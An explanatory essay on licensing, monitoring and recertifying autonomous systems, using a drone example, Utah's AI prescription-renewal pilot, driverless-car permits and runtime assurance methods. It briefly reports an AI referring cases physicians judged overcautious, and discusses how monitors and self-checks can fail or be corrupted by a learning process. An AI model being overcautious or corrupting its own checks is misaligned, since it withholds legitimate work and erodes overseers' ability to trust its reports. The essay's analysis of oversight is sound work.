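Their example is a reconnaissance aircraft that plans its own flight paths. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, which is dangerous near trees, buildings and utility poles. The authority would therefore license it at first only for light wind over flat terrain. Later it would allow either stronger wind or terrain with obstacles, but not both together, and it would allow general operations only at the end. The caution about combining them is sensible. Suppose the inspection drone passes two metres from poles in still air, and drifts up to three metres off course in strong wind over open fields. It would have a clean record in each condition but could still hit a pole on a windy day.

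Tate and colleagues would put a system into use as soon as its licence was broad enough to be useful, and would use data from its flights to support a wider licence. But a year of flights in light wind gives almost no data about strong wind, so it supports renewing a light-wind licence much better than extending it. To extend it, the manufacturer has to fly the system outside the licence's limits, for instance in slightly stronger wind over empty ground, with a pilot ready to take over.

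The framework requires six activities. Developers state their requirements explicitly, use formal methods, and build a virtual test bed in which they can swap real modules for simulated ones. They monitor the system while it runs and, if it learns, recertify it periodically. They also build "normative oracles", independent models of how the system ought to behave.

Tate and colleagues compare the three parts of a normative oracle to an answer key, a grader and a score. For the drone, the answer key could be a rule that it stays at least two metres from every obstacle. The grader would compare the drone's track with a surveyed map of the site, and the score could be the share of the flight that kept to the rule. An oracle only has to judge results, which is often much easier than choosing actions. For example, it is easier to see that a vehicle got stuck than to find it a good path through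 rough ground.

Testers can use the same oracle from the earliest simulation to the last field trial, but it can easily lose its independence from the manufacturer. If the surveyors work from the manufacturer's list of obstacles, anything missing from that list, such as the wires of a temporary mast, will also be missing from the map. The oracle will then give the highest score to a drone that passes ten centimetres from a wire.

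### How far the driving-licence analogy holds

Tate and colleagues use the driving licence as their model. An authority issues a licence based on the applicant's age, training, road test and earlier record, and requires separate licences for buses and motorcycles.

By the same arithmetic as for flight hours, a 40-minute driving test without a dangerous error shows with 95% confidence only that the candidate averages fewer than one such error every 13 minutes. Nearly all of the examiner's confidence comes from prior knowledge of how people behave, so the analogy depends on how much of that knowledge applies to a trained network.

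People who have one skill tend to have related ones. Someone who can read road signs and park between two cars can almost certainly tell a child from a plastic bag, so driving examiners don't test for it. A network can have one skill without the related ones. For example, it might avoid 3,000 steel cables and then hit the first one that has a plastic coating.

Examiners also know how people fail. Drivers get tired, drunk and distracted, and traffic law deals with each of these. But a machine can fail in ways that hardly any person would. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it.

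The analogy also assumes that the licensee changes slowly. A driver who learns to ride a motorcycle doesn't forget how to drive a car, but a network can lose an old skill in a single round of retraining. Every drone that receives the update then loses that skill, whereas a driving licence granted by mistake puts only one bad driver on the road. Drivers also have reasons to be careful, since they can be hurt, fined or banned. None of this deters the drone's network, so any penalty has to fall on the company.

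Other differences favour the machine. Software can enforce a restriction, for example by stopping the drone from taking off in strong wind, while drivers can ignore the restrictions on their licences. An authority can ground every copy of a network within minutes. A thousand copies can together build up a record that no driver could match in a lifetime.

Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, suggests measuring why a system acts, as well as what it does, to gain confidence about situations that nobody tested. If the system hits a tree, testers should be able to tell from the instruments whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, had no information that trees are solid, planned a bad path, or steered into it to avoid something worse. A system that consistently acts for the right reasons should also behave well in new places. This approach suits an agent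 made of separate modules with readable outputs. It is much harder to apply to a single network that turns images into steering commands, because the network may have no separate step that represents a tree, and methods for looking inside it are still unreliable.

### Pedigree and precedent

Something else has to replace the examiner's background knowledge. One candidate is the agent's pedigree: its data, its training method, the network it started from and the developer's record. Another is precedent, meaning how similar agents have performed. Tate and colleagues would accept a developer's track record and earlier successful uses of a module as evidence, and the Defense Department's 2015 strategy compared such precedent to case law.

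Suppose the manufacturer has trained 20 earlier networks by the same procedure, and all of them met their claims in service. If they are a fair sample of what the procedure produces, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that less than 14% of the networks it produces are bad. Bringing that figure below 10% would take 29 successes out of 29. This is weak evidence compared with 300,000 flight hours, but it is available before the new drone has flown, and it could support the starting belief that the conservative calculations need.

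The 20 networks have to be independent, though. If the manufacturer made them all by adjusting one base network, they probably share its weaknesses and may provide little more evidence than a single network would.

A register of agents would also need to copy two features of case law. First, lawyers can argue that a precedent doesn't apply because the facts were different. For the drone, an assessor would have to judge whether a new camera or a new type of bridge makes an older network's record irrelevant, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between networks that predicts whether they will fail alike. Second, courts record the cases that went badly. A register would have to include agents that failed, and networks that a company trained and quietly dropped, or the agents' record would look better than it is.

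### Utah's permission to renew prescriptions

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) has given a health technology company, Doctronic, something close to a limited licence. For 12 months from January 2026, the company may use an AI system to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, but it may not start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled substances. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state officials waived legal requirements that did not allow AI to prescribe, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

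The rollout has three phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every renewal in Phase 1. Accounts differ on when this requirement ends. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the figure as the first 250 patients. HLTH (2026) gives it as the first 250 refills, followed by checks on 10% of cases and eventually random audits.

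The difference matters because the list contains about 190 drugs, so 250 reviews in total would average little more than one per drug. Even if 250 reviews in each class found no harmful errors, they would show with 95% confidence only that such errors affect fewer than 1.2% of renewals in that class.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah has published from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

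If the system had worked alone, about 6% of all requests would therefore have ended in a renewal that a physician was not yet ready to approve. Many of those renewals would probably have been harmless. But the physicians judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it never asked about. Agreement between the physicians and the AI is weaker evidence than the patients' later outcomes.

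Doctronic had also told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That figure comes from a different operating domain, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) warns that urgent care and long-term treatment are not interchangeable, because a drug taken long term may stop being suitable as a patient's kidney function, blood pressure or mood changes.

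The memorandum shows how an authority can narrow a licence. After criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the Office proposed to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For three drugs that reduce clotting, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply limited to 30 days and a visit to a physician at about 90 days. It also wanted current laboratory results for those drugs and a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, even though the list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Outside critics had found gaps in the list, as a site survey might find missing obstacles for the drone.

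In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the Office refused and described the system as "operating safely at the standard of care".

In October the state announced three more pilots, including a second one for prescription refills, run by a company called August AI. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), licensed prescribers will at first check August AI's refills before they reach the patient, and later only afterwards. Under a draft law for 2027, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider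 evaluates the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them. Checking refills afterwards would not meet that definition.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a general licensing framework for clinical AI. Any such framework would face a problem that Michelle Mello of Stanford called "scope creep". Once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny.

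### Permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company with a deployment permit has to describe the roads, speeds and conditions it designed its cars for, and needs further approval to expand into new ones. This sequence is close to the one Tate and colleagues proposed for their aircraft.

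The DMV can also withdraw permission. Three weeks after the Cruise accident, it suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A licence that depends on the holder's own reports needs misrepresentation as a ground for withdrawal, because an authority that has received false reports no longer knows how far to trust its other evidence.

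Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is still bringing into force, regulates the vehicle separately from the business that runs it. The authority approves the vehicle and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board is in charge, the operator needs a licence too. This would cover remote staff, who can make mistakes that approving the software alone would not address.

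### What survives an update

When the manufacturer retrains the drone's network, some of the evidence for its licence disappears and some remains:

| Evidence for the old version | After an update to the weights |
|---|---|
| Tests and simulations of the whole drone | The results lapse, but the manufacturer can reuse the test sites, scenarios and simulator |
| Proof about the network | Lapses, because the old weights are among its premises |
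| Proof about the monitor's braking logic | Stands if its assumptions about speed, delay and braking still hold |
| Staged rescues | Stand for approaches like those tested; the rate at which the network needs rescuing has to be measured again |
| Training records | Records of the old data stand; the new data and the new training run need their own |
| Inspection of internals | Lapses, because the signal that causes braking may have changed |
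| Survey of obstacles at inspection sites | Stands until the sites or the operating domain change |
| Service history | Counts in part |

An update can also invalidate evidence that seems unrelated to the network. If the new network needs more computing time and shares a processor with the monitor, the monitor may react more slowly than the proof about its braking logic assumes.

Service history is the hardest to judge. Manufacturers usually release a new version because they think it is better. Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao showed in 2020 that assuming only that the new version is as good as the old one isn't cautious. Even if an assessor is certain that the new version is more reliable, starting from their beliefs about the old one can make them too confident after a period without failures.

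An improvement can make the remaining faults harder to find. Suppose the assessor gives the old network a 50% chance of never colliding and a 50% chance of colliding once every 1,000 hours on average. If the same odds applied to the new network, 5,000 hours without a collision would raise the probability that it never collides to 99.3%, because a drone with the higher collision rate would almost certainly have collided by then.

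Suppose that retraining has removed most of the faults in the bad case, so that a faulty drone collides only once in 50,000 hours. The new network is then at least as safe as the old one in either case. Yet the same 5,000 clean hours raise the probability that it never collides only to 52.5%, because a faulty drone would now usually get through 5,000 hours without a collision, even though its collision rate would still be twice the one claimed. Littlewood and his colleagues therefore combine the old system's record with an explicit degree of confidence that the new one is better, and then calculate conservatively.

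The belief that an update improves a trained network also needs its own evidence. A new version can score higher on average and still be worse at detecting thin cables. A company can evaluate an update and still miss a serious new fault, as Waymo did with its August 2025 release, which made its cars pass stopped school buses.

### Approving changes in advance

If every update required a new licence, manufacturers might leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork. The FDA lets companies seek approval for a medical device and future changes to it at the same time. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in 2022, and it published final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

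The company submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make. The plan sets out how the company will gather data, retrain, test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The company can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application, but has to apply again for significant changes outside it.

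A plan for the drone might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network on new pictures of cables as long as the camera, top speed and operating domain stay the same. Each retrained version would have to pass the detection tests and need no more rescues than the approved version.

If the rule allows each version to detect 1% fewer cables than the one before, ten updates could reduce detection by almost 10% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the authority originally approved prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test images from time to time to keep the test set independent.

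This approach could work for some agents that keep learning too. The drones could collect experience in the field while the manufacturer trains a candidate network elsewhere, tests it and releases it once a month. The authority would then assess a series of frozen networks. The disadvantage is that a drone that encounters a new kind of wire might not learn to avoid it until the next release.

### Safety cases that change during use

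A written safety case can go out of date between renewals. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) proposes that engineers write only part of the case before deployment and let software complete it during operation.

One example is an underwater vehicle that measures the sea. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 metres, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. If a sensor slows down or fails, a controller checks combinations of speed and active sensors against these requirements and selects one that meets them. The result of the check becomes new evidence in the assurance case. If the controller can't find a suitable combination within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

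This does recertify the system during use, but only for a narrow kind of change. The controller chooses among settings whose effects engineers have already described in a small mathematical model, and they have no such model for the effects of a million new weights. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the underlying vehicle and its requirements are correct.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, deal with larger changes, such as software updates. Their framework links each claim to the evidence behind it and records an estimate of the work needed to produce that evidence again. After a change, an analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers start with those that are most critical to safety or take the least work to restore. So far they have built only the part that works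 before deployment, which they tried on a scenario with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The analysis can also miss affected claims if links are missing. For example, if nobody recorded that the monitor shares a processor with the network, the claim about the monitor's reaction time would remain marked as valid.

A third method updates the confidence in a claim as results come in. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) tests it in a driving simulator on a network that detects traffic cones. Before deployment, the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. During the simulated drive, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the network missed at least half of the cones within range in a video frame. After every ten frames, the method converted the violation count into a subjective-logic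 opinion and used that opinion to update the confidence in the claim.

The method would react very slowly if it simply added new results to old ones. If three of the ten frames contained violations and each frame counted as much as one cone, the success rate would fall only from 95.66% to 95.55%. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief when violations occur. In their simulations, confidence dropped immediately and recovered slowly.

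That is a reasonable choice for safety, although the number is no longer an ordinary probability. Using the method on the drone presents two larger obstacles. The simulator records where every cone is, but a real drone can't count the cables it has failed to detect. The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so on the drone, hours of flight through empty sky would raise confidence that it can detect cables. A better monitor would count only frames in which another source, such as a site survey, confirms that a cable is present.

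### Agents that certify themselves, and who checks the checker

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certifying" to describe an agent that checks whether it is still within the limits under which an authority certified it. They don't expect the agent to issue its own licence or recertify itself outside those limits.

For this, the agent needs a safety model, taken from the certification documents, that sets out the limits and assumptions, and a self model that describes its own parts and how they should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty, stop relying on it and notify the operator. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect.

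For the drone, such checks could cover wind speed, light, braking strength, reaction time and the identity of the network. They would be effective for enforcing the conditions of a licence, but they could not show that the conditions were well chosen or that the drone is safe when it meets them all. If an agent keeps learning, its self model also has to change as the agent learns. If the same training process updates both the network and the model used to check it, one error can corrupt both in a way that makes them agree.

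The checks themselves can also go untested. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's system for broadcasting its position. Testers had a rule for recognising misaligned data packets, which developers then built into the aircraft's software so that it could recover from such packets automatically. But nobody set a standard for the recovery or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

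One response is to add indicators that show when a safety indicator may itself be unreliable, as Daniel Ratiu and colleagues propose in work cited by Herd and Heinemann. For instance, the manufacturer could track how often the drone's near-miss detector disagrees with recordings from a camera on the ground. Each added indicator needs its own evidence, however, so the authority eventually has to rely on a part that is simple enough to verify and that the learning process can't alter.

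An authority could therefore require the drone's licence checker to run on a separate processor, with software that only a signed update can change. Inspectors could also test it without warning, for example by feeding it a false reading of strong wind and seeing whether it keeps the drone on the ground.
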